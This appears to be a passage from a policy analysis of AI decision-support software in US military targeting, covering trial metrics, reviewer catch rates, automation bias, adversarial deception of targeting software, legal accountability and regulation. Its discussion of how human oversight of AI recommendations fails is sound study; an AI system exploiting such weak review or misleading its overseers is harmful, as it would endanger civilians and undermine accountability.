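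In the spring, months before the hearing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and said that AI was not making lethal decisions. Pentagon spokesmen have said much the same. These statements do not answer the witnesses, who assume that a person approves the strike and question how much that approval achieves. Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. He is probably right, but that leaves open the question of what that person knew about the building.

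In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western forces cannot keep their current form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as speed up targeting. Some of those judgements go beyond the law. In British doctrine, a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether they should.

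Palantir's new checks use AI for oversight, and they could be valuable because software can recheck thousands of files that staff don't have time to open. But if the analyst's note from 2019 is still in a separate system, a program that rechecks the main database will not find it. The program might detect the football pitch in the images if someone has set it to search for such features.

### What the trials did not test

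The school was a planned target, whereas the American trials at Nellis concentrated on dynamic targeting. Staff could have rechecked the building at any time in the previous decade. They were under pressure because the administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and a simulated battle with moving targets does not reproduce that pressure.

No published account of the trials mentions a target file that was years out of date, or a correction stored in a system that the crew could not open. Organisers could easily test how crews handle an outdated file by putting a former barracks on the target list, providing recent images that show it has become a clinic, and counting how many crews check the images. They could then repeat the test with 1,000 targets on the list instead of ten.

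Before the attack on Iran, some staff at Central Command apparently believed, wrongly, that the software checked the age of its data, and nobody corrected them. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often think such tools do something different from what the contract specifies. At the DASH sprints, an operator with the same misunderstanding could have asked the developer sitting nearby.

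### What secrecy hides

Some of the secrecy could lead to more mistakes. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the Minab strike, but Central Command has let only a handful of officers see their answers, according to Cohen's sources. That information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran.

Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the 13,000 strikes, besides the one at Minab, were mistakes. Journalists and UN investigators look into a strike on a school full of children, but a mistaken strike on a disused warehouse may never appear in any count of errors.

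The number of proposed targets that staff rejected would be especially informative, but neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published such a figure. If staff rejected 300 before the first day because the intelligence was too old, they were checking and the school was a rare miss, whereas if they rejected only three, hardly anyone was checking and other out-of-date entries probably got through.

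## What the trials measured and how their conditions differ from war

Trial organisers can count how many of the software's proposals people rejected, and check whether those rejections were correct, without revealing anything about a real target list. The U.S. Air Force and Army have not published such a count from any of the trials described above. Most of the figures they have published are speeds and quantities.

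| Case | Task | Data | Who judged the answers | Measures | What people did | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capstone 24B, 2024 | Steps from fix to target | Simulated | Not stated | Speed, scale, accuracy | Assigned forces from a shared map | A claim of "potential", no figures |
| Experiment 3, 2025 | Planning strikes | Simulated | Observers noted differences | Operators' plans against the software's | Made their own plans | General remarks, no scores |
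| DASH 1 to 3, 2025 | One planning function per sprint | Simulated | Unnamed evaluators | Speed, options, validity, workload | Planned with and without software | Speeds, counts and some validity scores |
| MASH, 2026 | Three linked functions | Simulated | Not stated | Speed, number and quality of plans | Planned with three linked programs | One team's estimate of its speed |
| Scarlet Dragon, from 2020 | Finding and striking practice targets | Real images and weapons | The Corps and a testing contractor | Efficiency of targeting | Narrowed the targets, switched off weak algorithms | Transfer times and a staffing claim |
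| African Lion, 2026 | An artillery strike on a range | Real equipment, practice target | Not stated | Time to a decision | Approved the target, ordered the strike | One officer's times |
| West Point, 2025 | Identifying aircraft | Pictures in a survey | Researchers who knew the answers | Answers changed after advice | Answered, saw advice, answered again | Detailed results |

Only the West Point study reports how often people followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could work this out because they knew what each aircraft was. Simulation organisers also know what every simulated vehicle is, so they could report the same figure for trained operators doing a much more realistic task.

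### Illustration 1: one fast step in a 60-minute cycle

Suppose an attack takes 60 minutes from finding the target to assessing the strike, and staff spend 16 of those minutes working out options. Software that does this in eight seconds, as in Major General Claude's account of DASH 2, would save 15 minutes and 52 seconds, shortening the attack by about 26% to just over 44 minutes. Even instantaneous software would save only about 27%, because identifying the target, getting approval and flying to it would take as long as before. If an officer then needs five extra minutes to check options that staff did not write, the saving falls to 18%.

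A faster step can matter more when targets are queuing. Suppose one crew plans strikes one at a time, at 16 minutes each, and no other step occupies the staff for more than five minutes per target. Planning then limits the headquarters to fewer than four targets an hour. With the software, the slowest step takes five minutes, so the limit rises to 12 an hour. If that step is the officer's check of each target's identity, targets now wait for him, and he is under pressure to hurry. A trial that times only the planning would not show this change.

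### Illustration 2: reading 6,000 options

Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. At ten seconds per option, one person would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to review 6,000.

In practice a crew would look only at the top of the list. Reading the best three options for each of the 20 or so problems would take ten minutes and leave 99% of the options unread. Colonel Ohlund, who directs the sprints, reasonably argues for producing the rest. DVIDS quotes him as saying that machines can explore many courses of action and staff execute only some, "ensuring options remain open as the situation develops". If a tanker has to turn back, for example, the software may already have a plan that works without it.

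The value of having many options depends on how different they are. If 300 options for one target consist of ten plans with 30 start times each, and all ten plans use the same tanker, losing that tanker would make all 300 unworkable. The number of distinct workable plans would therefore be more informative than the total number of options.

### Illustration 3: 50 targets among 1,000 objects

In the sprints, a plan counted as valid if evaluators judged it workable, so a plan to destroy a civilian truck could count as valid. Testers need other measures to judge how well software finds targets. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational tests of AI systems, defines three. Applied to targeting, accuracy is the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly, precision is the share of flagged objects that are targets, and recall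 is the share of targets that the software flags.

Suppose a drone films 1,000 objects, 50 of which are real targets. The software detects 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. On average it flags 47.5 real targets (95% of 50) and 47.5 other objects (5% of 950). Its accuracy is 95%, but its precision is 50%, meaning that half the objects it sends to the reviewer are not real targets.

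| Review | Real targets approved | Wrong objects approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| Reviewer catches half the wrong objects | 47.5 | 23.75 | 33% |
| Reviewer catches nine in ten | 47.5 | 4.75 | 9% |

Even the careful reviewer approves nearly five wrong objects. The table also assumes that he never rejects a real target. If he also rejected one in ten of the real targets the software flagged, he would approve about 43 of the 50, and seven would escape, including the two or three that the software never flagged.

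The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common targets are. On a practice range where 500 of the 1,000 objects were targets, the same software would flag 475 real targets and 25 other objects, so only 5% of its flags would be wrong. In a town with ten targets among 1,000 objects, it would flag about ten real targets and 50 other objects, so more than 80% of its flags would be wrong. The share of correct flags on a range therefore doesn't predict the share in a town. Testers should publish the detection and false-alarm rates separately so that commanders can estimate the share for other places, although crowded streets may make those rates worse too.

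### Workload and trust

The Air Force has had good advice on what to measure besides workload. An expert committee of the National Academies wrote *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research, for the 711th Human Performance Wing, the unit that later collected workload data in the DASH sprints. The review discusses situation awareness, meaning how well people understand what is happening around them, and out-of-the-loop recovery time, which is how long people need to take over when the software can no longer handle the situation. A crew with a light workload but poor situation awareness would struggle if the software failed.

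*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), lists data for DASH 2 on operators' performance, workload and "teaming dynamics". It says the findings confirmed that AI can speed up decisions "while keeping humans at the center of the process". Workload scores could not confirm that humans stayed at the center. To confirm it, the Air Force would have to show what people changed in the software's plans and whether the changes helped.

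Trust is even easier to misread. Operators' trust in the software rose during DASH 3, but that is an improvement only if the software was trustworthy. Researchers usually measure trust with rating scales, and the committee found that they had yet to establish which of the many competing scales were reliable. Behavior can reveal more. The War Zone describes tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. A questionnaire would record his distrust, but to judge whether it was justified, researchers would also need to know what the assistant would have done.

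### What the trials rarely report

A team's overall score cannot replace the missing counts of wrong options that crews accepted and right ones that they rejected. A crew that accepts every plan gets the same score as a crew that corrects five wrong plans and spoils five right ones.

The published accounts of the sprints also give only the frequency of errors, not their severity. Two programs that each produced three bad plans in 100 would both be 97% valid, even if one program's bad plans would leave a fighter short of fuel and force it to turn back, while the other's would hit a hospital. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors as well as their frequency.

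The trials don't measure civilian harm because simulations contain no civilians unless the organisers add them, and practice targets stand on empty ranges. Organisers could add simulated civilians and record how many were close enough to be harmed by each weapon. This would reveal some errors that checking the target's identity would miss, such as when a crew correctly identifies a launcher but accepts a warhead big enough to destroy the farmhouse next to it.

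How crews perform after many hours of work is also unknown. They can tire, and the way they share information can change. The National Academies committee describes an experiment by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI teammate volunteered less information than human teammates did. Over time, the people on its team also volunteered less, and coordination suffered. A one-hour test could end before this happens.

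The software can also become less accurate through concept drift, in which the relationship between what the sensors record and what it means changes, so patterns in the training data no longer hold. The committee gives the example of a program that searches images for targets in a region unlike the one it was trained on. The committee found that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking for drift or for telling operators how well a program suited the current problem.

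### Errors that the software and the reviewer share

The reviewer in the third illustration needs a way to find nine errors in ten. Suppose a database wrongly lists a clinic as a barracks. The software puts a barracks symbol on the map and ranks the building as a target, and a language model writes a summary that calls it a barracks. An officer who compares the map, the ranking and the summary will find that they agree, but all three come from the same database entry, so their agreement is not evidence that the entry is right.

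Suppose, for illustration, that the software makes five errors in every 100 recommendations. A reviewer with good information of his own catches 90% of them, so an average of 0.5 errors get through. If four of the five errors come from data that he also relies on, he catches none of those four and has a 90% chance of catching the fifth, so an average of 4.1 get through. His catch rate falls from 90% to 18%, although he is just as careful as before. A second reviewer looking at the same screen would catch hardly any more.

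People can sometimes catch an error without any data beyond the software's own. They may notice a contradiction, such as a truck moving at the speed of an aircraft. Experienced operators may also know something the database lacks, such as that cloud can block an infrared weapon's sensor. Neither helps with the clinic, because nothing on the screen looks odd and the officer has never been to the town.

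The officer needs an independent source to catch that error, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street. A second program would help only if it used different data. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no independent source when their radar showed a missile that did not exist.

A good program and a good reviewer may make a poor team. In *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the National Academies report, Quandt highlights the report's point that the members' individual performance does not guarantee the team's success. The National Academies committee also cites a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy as evidence that people with AI support can do worse than people without it.

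### How the trials differ from war

| Condition | In the trials | In war |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | At Scarlet Dragon, finding an inflatable tank was a success | The enemy studies the software and tries to fool it |
| Communications | The published results do not cover lost links | Jamming and damage cut or delay data |
| Age of data | Organisers usually prepare data for the event | Files may be years out of date |
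| Civilians | Absent from ranges and from published scores | They live and work near targets |
| Weather | In the DASH sprints, staff announced its effects by hand | It affects sensors, aircraft and weapons at once |
| Fatigue | Events last days or a few weeks | Crews work for months, including at night |
| Consequences | A mistake lowers a score | Mistakes and delays can both kill people |
| Developers | They often sit near the operators | Operators may have nobody to ask |

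Average error rates from trials are less useful when an enemy tries to deceive the software. The committee mentions a Tesla that drove at 85 miles per hour instead of 35 because of a small piece of tape on a road sign. Software that misses 3% of launchers in a trial could miss far more in war, because an enemy who discovers a paint pattern that the software misses will put it on every launcher. The Department of Defense's manual therefore tells testers to include deliberate attacks on the software, such as misleading inputs and corrupted training data.

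Lost communications may be hard to notice. A crew on the radio hears when a unit stops answering, but a map may keep showing the unit where it was 20 minutes ago. The committee describes a method by Gorman and colleagues for measuring how people and machines in a simulated system behave before, during and after a disruption. In a targeting trial, organisers could cut one data link and count how many of the crew's next orders relied on old positions.

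In medicine, a deep-learning program for detecting diabetic eye disease was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The committee attributes this to several features of the clinics and of how people worked there, which researchers discovered only in the field. It contrasts the program with successful medical software whose developers had worked iteratively with users in the places where they used it.

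Having developers in the room, as in the DASH sprints, helps with software design but is a poor way to measure how a crew will manage without them. The organisers could keep the developers for the first week and send them home before the final runs.

Some of these differences can make the software look better in trials than it would in war, and others can make it look worse. In war, tired planners would probably make more mistakes, so the software's plans would look better by comparison, but tired reviewers would also catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Officers may check more carefully when civilians could die, as the Israeli experiments suggest, but an incoming missile gives them a strong reason to hurry. No standard adjustment can convert a score from Las Vegas into one for a war.

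### The defence of early trials

The sprints' organisers can fairly reply that early trials are meant to discover what the software needs, not to certify it for war. Ohlund told the Department of War that DASH 2 had allowed his team to "refine requirements". He told SIGNAL Media that generating courses of action was "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". Claude said a two-week sprint left no time to build in checks and balances. By this standard, discovering that the software lacked weather data was a success, because it took only a few days in an office and did not waste a missile. A large, careful trial would also waste operators' time if developers were going to rewrite the program the following week.

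The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports this way of working. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because small changes in the input can alter the output, developers change the system quickly, and the results of one test may not apply to the next version. It therefore recommends that testers join during prototyping and experimentation, and that they treat testing as a continuing "campaign of learning" rather than a series of separate events.

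The defence applies better to the sprints than to some of the claims about them. After DASH 2, Colonel Zall said it had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Henley's report on MASH includes the claim that the software was "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. A trial meant only to identify requirements can't support that claim. In *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, Edwards (2026) reports an Air Force officer saying that the sprints' framework allows capabilities "validated" at the event to move to classified networks, where operators will use them. If a sprint counts as validation, it serves partly as a certification test.

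The Pentagon has procedures for testing the software before it reaches units. Its manual requires testers to assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. But the December 2024 version excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook also leaves much of that subject to later editions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was already part of Maven by then. The services can still test language models, but they will not find instructions for doing so in these two documents.

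Early trials should also look for what people need. If crews cannot tell how old a record is, developers should learn that before they finish the display. Even a two-week sprint is long enough to include ten planted errors. The guidebook says that early tests of human-machine teaming and of calibrated trust (trust that matches how well the system works) are critical to avoid costly rework. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the Air Force, lists too little attention to how people and systems work together among the shortcomings in AI testing.

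### A trial that could measure the human's contribution

The Air Force already has much of what such a trial would need. Experiment 3 compared people's plans with the software's on the same problems, and DASH 3 rotated operators with different levels of experience. A fuller design would compare four conditions.

| Condition | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| People only | Crews plan with their existing tools | Normal human performance |
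| Software only | The software's top option stands, without review | Performance without people |
| Combined | Crews see the recommendation and make the final choice | Performance of the team |
| Combined, with a separate source | Crews can also request a new image or another sensor's data | The value of independent information |

The software-only condition needs no crew, because evaluators can score the software's top options afterwards. Nobody would fire a weapon based on the software's output alone, but the score shows how the team would have done if people had accepted every top option.

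The organisers would plant errors in the recommendations. Some should be obvious, such as a tank assigned to an air mission, and others subtle, such as an infrared weapon chosen despite cloud. Some should come from a false record that also appears on the crew's map. The organisers should also include correct recommendations that look strange, so that crews can't score well by rejecting anything unusual. The manual requires testers to keep a set of test data from the developers, which can include erroneous inputs. The organisers should keep these scenarios from the developers too.

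Errors should be about as rare as they are in good software, so each crew will see only a few and the trial needs many crews. Suppose 24 crews each review 100 recommendations, four of them with planted errors. If they catch 72 of the 96 errors, their catch rate is 75%, and the true rate is probably between about 65% and 83%. The range would be somewhat wider if some crews were much better than others. A single crew that caught three of its four errors would also score 75%, but its true rate could be from about 30% to 95%.

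Half the crews should start with the software, so that practice does not favour it as it did in the sprints. The organisers also need two scenarios of similar difficulty, and should swap them between conditions so that neither condition always gets the easier one.

At least two evaluators should score every plan without knowing who or what produced it, using rules written before the trial. They should record the severity of each error separately, because combining delays, wasted missiles and dead civilians into a single number would hide the differences that commanders most need to see.

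The system should log which data the crew opened, how long they looked and whether they accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation. A final score alone could be very misleading. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100. People correct six of its ten errors but spoil five of its good plans, so the team gets 91 right and the review appears to have added almost nothing. But if four of the six errors would have killed civilians and the five spoiled plans only caused delays, the review was well worth doing. From the log, the Air Force would also learn which good plans people distrusted, so it could improve the training or the display.

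At least one run should last a full shift without the developers present. Late in the shift, the organisers could make the software fail and measure how long the crew takes to recover.

People who know that a trial contains planted errors will look harder for them than they would on an ordinary night. Organisers could reduce this effect by spreading the errors over weeks of routine training, but they could not safely plant any in real operations. They would also have to repeat the trial, because companies keep changing their software. The National Academies committee wants users to test each update before release, especially when it changes what the screen shows or how the system behaves. For example, if an update removes the date beside each record, crews may stop catching outdated records.

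## Who answers for a strike that software helped to choose

If an update hides the date of a record and a crew then destroys a clinic, the crew shares the mistake with the commander who set the pace, the testers who passed the update, the officials who bought the software and the engineers who wrote it. The law of war places its duties mainly on the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack. The others answer under contracts and administrative rules, if at all, and investigators will struggle to establish what they did unless someone documented it.

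### The duties in an attack

The main treaty rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts the basic duties as binding. Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters, military objectives, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The duty of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

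"Feasible" generally means whatever is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew watching a truck prepare to fire at a ship can check less than a staff with a week to study a building. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that a force cannot deliberately shorten the time for verifying targets and then use the lack of time as an excuse. The argument is persuasive for a planned strike, where the force itself chooses when to attack. With the truck, the enemy largely sets the deadline, although the force still decided beforehand how many analysts would be on duty.

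### What the approving officer has to know

An officer who approves a strike does not have to verify everything in person. Commanders have always relied on analysts and instruments, and the law judges them by the information reasonably available at the time. Approving a software recommendation is therefore not unlawful in itself, but the officer has to know enough about it to judge whether relying on it is reasonable.

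Suppose the person deciding on a strike sees a vehicle labelled "launcher, 91%" on his screen. He needs to know which sensors or records produced the label, how old the data is, and how often labels with that score have been right in similar terrain and weather. He also needs to know whether any independent source supports the label. To judge proportionality, he has to know who is nearby and what destroying the vehicle would achieve. He can get almost none of this from the score, and the law sets no percentage at which a target counts as verified. Under Additional Protocol I, if he still doubts whether a person is a civilian, or whether a school is in military use, he must presume that the person or the school is protected.

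Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that decision-support software has largely escaped regulation because people see it as a mere aid to human decisions. They think the speed and scale of AI-enabled targeting, the systems' errors and users' cognitive biases could lead to breaches of the duty of precautions, especially in combination. For example, an officer who has 30 seconds instead of an hour to look into a doubtful label, from software that is wrong one time in ten, can only approve or refuse without really knowing whether the label is right. Their legal argument does not establish how often such breaches happen.

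Responsibility is harder to assign when the system holds the decisive fact but does not display it. If the database records that the last image is eight years old but the officer's screen omits the date, the force has information that the officer lacks. It would be hard to say that he personally failed to verify the target, unless he knew that dates were missing and did not ask. The people who designed and accepted the display bear more of the fault, although they took no part in the attack.

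Software can also distort the judgement of proportionality. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that relying too much on computational models can displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires, and may normalise civilian harm. One example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior commander must approve a strike. If the software estimates three deaths and the cut-off is five, an officer may take the strike to be proportionate. But three deaths could be excessive if the target is a truck that has already fired its only missile. An estimate is still more useful than a guess, provided the officer treats it as one input and asks what the strike would gain.

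The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, has long held that people must make these legal judgements and that machines may only inform them. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the ICRC has also warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. That warning concerns weapons that attack without approval, but part of it also applies to software that only makes recommendations. An officer who cannot predict when the software will be wrong does not know which recommendations to examine closely.

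### How far Directive 3000.09 reaches

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. For example, a ship's crew facing a volley of missiles may need to let a weapon fire by itself, while an attack in a town may need someone to examine each target. According to NDTV, the wording falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

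The Directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, even if the weapon's software pointed them out or ranked them. Maven is not a weapon, so if an officer uses it to choose a truck and then orders a missile strike, the Directive governs the missile, and the officer's choice of the truck meets the requirement for human selection. The missile would comply even if his information were ten years old. Doctrine, the rules of engagement and the law of war govern the quality of his choice.

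*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two kinds of system on criteria that include their effect on the decision to use force and how much of the targeting cycle they cover. By these criteria, a decision support system that proposes a thousand targets may deserve as much scrutiny as an autonomous missile that selects one.

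In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update the Directive and ordered yearly reviews of it. The Pentagon may have finished the update, but it does not appear to have published it. Trump wants the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. He also gave officials 120 days to develop a training curriculum and standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

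The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet about a presidential memorandum on AI, promises "clear lines of accountability under the Constitutional chain of command". The section on accountability makes commanders answerable for matters of censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken strikes.

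NDTV reports that the revised joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving towards more autonomy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials set deadlines for it two months later.

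### One wrong strike, from operator to vendor

Suppose software mislabels a fuel tanker as a missile launcher in the rain, and an American missile kills the driver and three people in a nearby farmhouse. Investigators find the following hypothetical failures.

| Person | What investigators find | What the person could face | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Confirmed the label in 15 seconds without opening a second image | Retraining, a reprimand or a charge of dereliction of duty | What the screen showed, which images he opened and when |
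| Commander | Ordered staff to clear every request within two minutes | A reprimand, loss of command or, in a grave case, prosecution | Orders about pace, the approval, the lawyer's advice |
| Tester | Tested the software only in dry weather | Consequences for his career | Test conditions, failures and warnings |
| Buyer | Accepted it before anyone had tested it in rain | Questions from inspectors and Congress, loss of the post | The signed acceptance and any waivers |
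| Vendor | Knew that rain caused this confusion and did not mention it | Repair costs, loss of the contract | Software versions, internal tests, messages to the buyer |

The operator's responsibility depends on what he could have done. If the second image clearly showed a tanker, he failed to take a feasible precaution by not opening it. But if it showed the same grey blur, opening it would have made no difference, and the 15 seconds he took make him look more careless than he was. Investigators therefore need the images as he saw them, as well as the times.

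The commander answers for approving the strike and for the two-minute rule. An honest mistake is generally not a war crime, because most of the relevant crimes require intent or at least recklessness. The military can still discipline the people who made it. In October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, after the crew mistook it for a building held by the Taliban. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

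A tester cannot promise that software will never fail. Human Rights Watch says that formal methods and simulations allow only a partial assessment of AI systems. It would be fairer to hold testers responsible for stating accurately what they tested and what they left out. If a tester wrote "not tested in rain" and the buyer accepted the program anyway, the buyer should explain why and say whether anyone told the crews. The buyer may have had a good reason, such as crews urgently needing the software, but should have recorded it before the strike.

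Victims have little chance of winning damages from an American vendor. Relatives of passengers killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped to build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992 because American law bars such claims over combat in wartime. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court also protected contractors that follow reasonably precise government specifications, provided that they warn the government of dangers they know about. In the tanker case, the vendor could lose the *Boyle* protection because it did not warn the government about rain, but it would keep the wartime protection.

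A state can owe reparation even if no individual is to blame. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Flight 655 victims, without admitting legal liability.

To find out why the software chose the tanker, investigators would also need to rerun the same version on the same data. Companies update these programs often, so that version may no longer exist. Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers remain fully accountable for the code and must treat anything the AI wrote as unverified. These rules cover programming, but the Pentagon could also apply them to recommended targets.

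### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern of blame after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the people who built it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel went out when the system commanded a valve to close, whether or not it had closed. Operators therefore thought the valve was shut while coolant escaped for more than two hours. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the panel had misled them. The case of the Patriot tactical director in 2003 is similar because an Army board recommended reprimanding him after his order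 to get ready caused an automatic launch.

In the tanker case, the records could shift blame towards the operator. The log contains his name and an exact figure, 15 seconds, while the buyer's decision may survive only as a line in the minutes of a meeting a year earlier. If the armed forces log every click by the operator but keep poor records of testing and purchasing, investigators will find his mistake first and may stop there.

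Many officers would reply that command responsibility already covers the case, because whoever approves a strike answers for it, whether the advice came from a sergeant, a radar or a program. An American soldier at the African Lion exercise told CBS News in *AI warfare is here* (2026), "We can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer." The joint doctrine is consistent with this view, and a general was among those disciplined over the Kunduz strike. The rule also gives commanders a reason to demand better software, since they will answer for the result.

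In its strict legal sense, though, command responsibility makes a commander liable only for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A program is not a subordinate, and if the operator made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The broader military principle that a commander answers for everything his unit does fits the tanker case much better. But it depends on the armed forces investigating themselves, and the report on the Minab school was still unpublished in late October.

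The broader principle does not solve Elish's problem either, because the commander may also be in the crumple zone. He did not choose the software, cannot inspect it and may never have heard of the missing test. It is reasonable to hold him responsible for his two-minute rule, which he controlled, but much less so for the software's behaviour in rain. Elish's few case studies cannot show how often this pattern occurs, and the Vincennes does not fit it, since nobody there faced disciplinary action.

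### Risks to the people who approve

An operator who helped to kill a family may suffer moral injury whether or not anyone punishes him. Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Software could make it worse if the operator later learns that he could have seen a warning with one click. Software could also weaken his sense of having decided anything, which might protect him but would be bad for the people being targeted. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn of an "erosion of moral agency" and of people taking too little part in targeting and not thinking critically enough about it. None of the published results from the American trials covers moral injury, so it is unknown which effect is stronger.

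Loss of skill is easier to foresee. Another of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. A targeting officer who has only reviewed the software's plans could be just as unprepared to make one when the network fails, and will also find it harder to recognise a bad plan. Armed forces could slow the decline by having crews regularly plan without the software, although this takes training time.

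Paperwork can create pressure to approve. In September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone equipment to units faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment. The memorandum does not concern strikes, and its rules may be sensible for getting tested equipment out of warehouses. But if strike requests worked the same way, refusing would take an officer longer than approving and would expose him to questions from above. To offset that pressure, officers would have to explain approvals too, or at least be promised that nobody will rank them by how often they refuse. They would need the same promise if the armed forces began to log overrides.

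Output quotas have a similar effect. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes a risk that judgement becomes "procedural rather than genuinely reflective" when commanders associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. An officer with 300 requests waiting will feel that stopping to question one delays all the others.

### International texts on automation bias

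The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy directly covers these officers. In a provision quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it says states should train personnel who "use or approve the use of" military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024. It applies to decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding, and there is little experimental evidence for the training it relies on.

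The UN talks on autonomous weapons could produce something stronger, but for a narrower set of systems. They are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A provisional text from May 2025 included a requirement to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

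At the conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN resolution in October in which 163 states called for negotiations. The ICRC wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest.

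Even a strong treaty might not apply to the tanker strike, because the talks concern autonomous weapons and an officer approved this target. The existing duties in attack still apply to him, but governments are not negotiating a treaty about the software that helped him choose it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about how much say a supplier should have over the use of its software. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights. Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use the software for any purpose it considered lawful. When talks failed, he designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and Anthropic sued.

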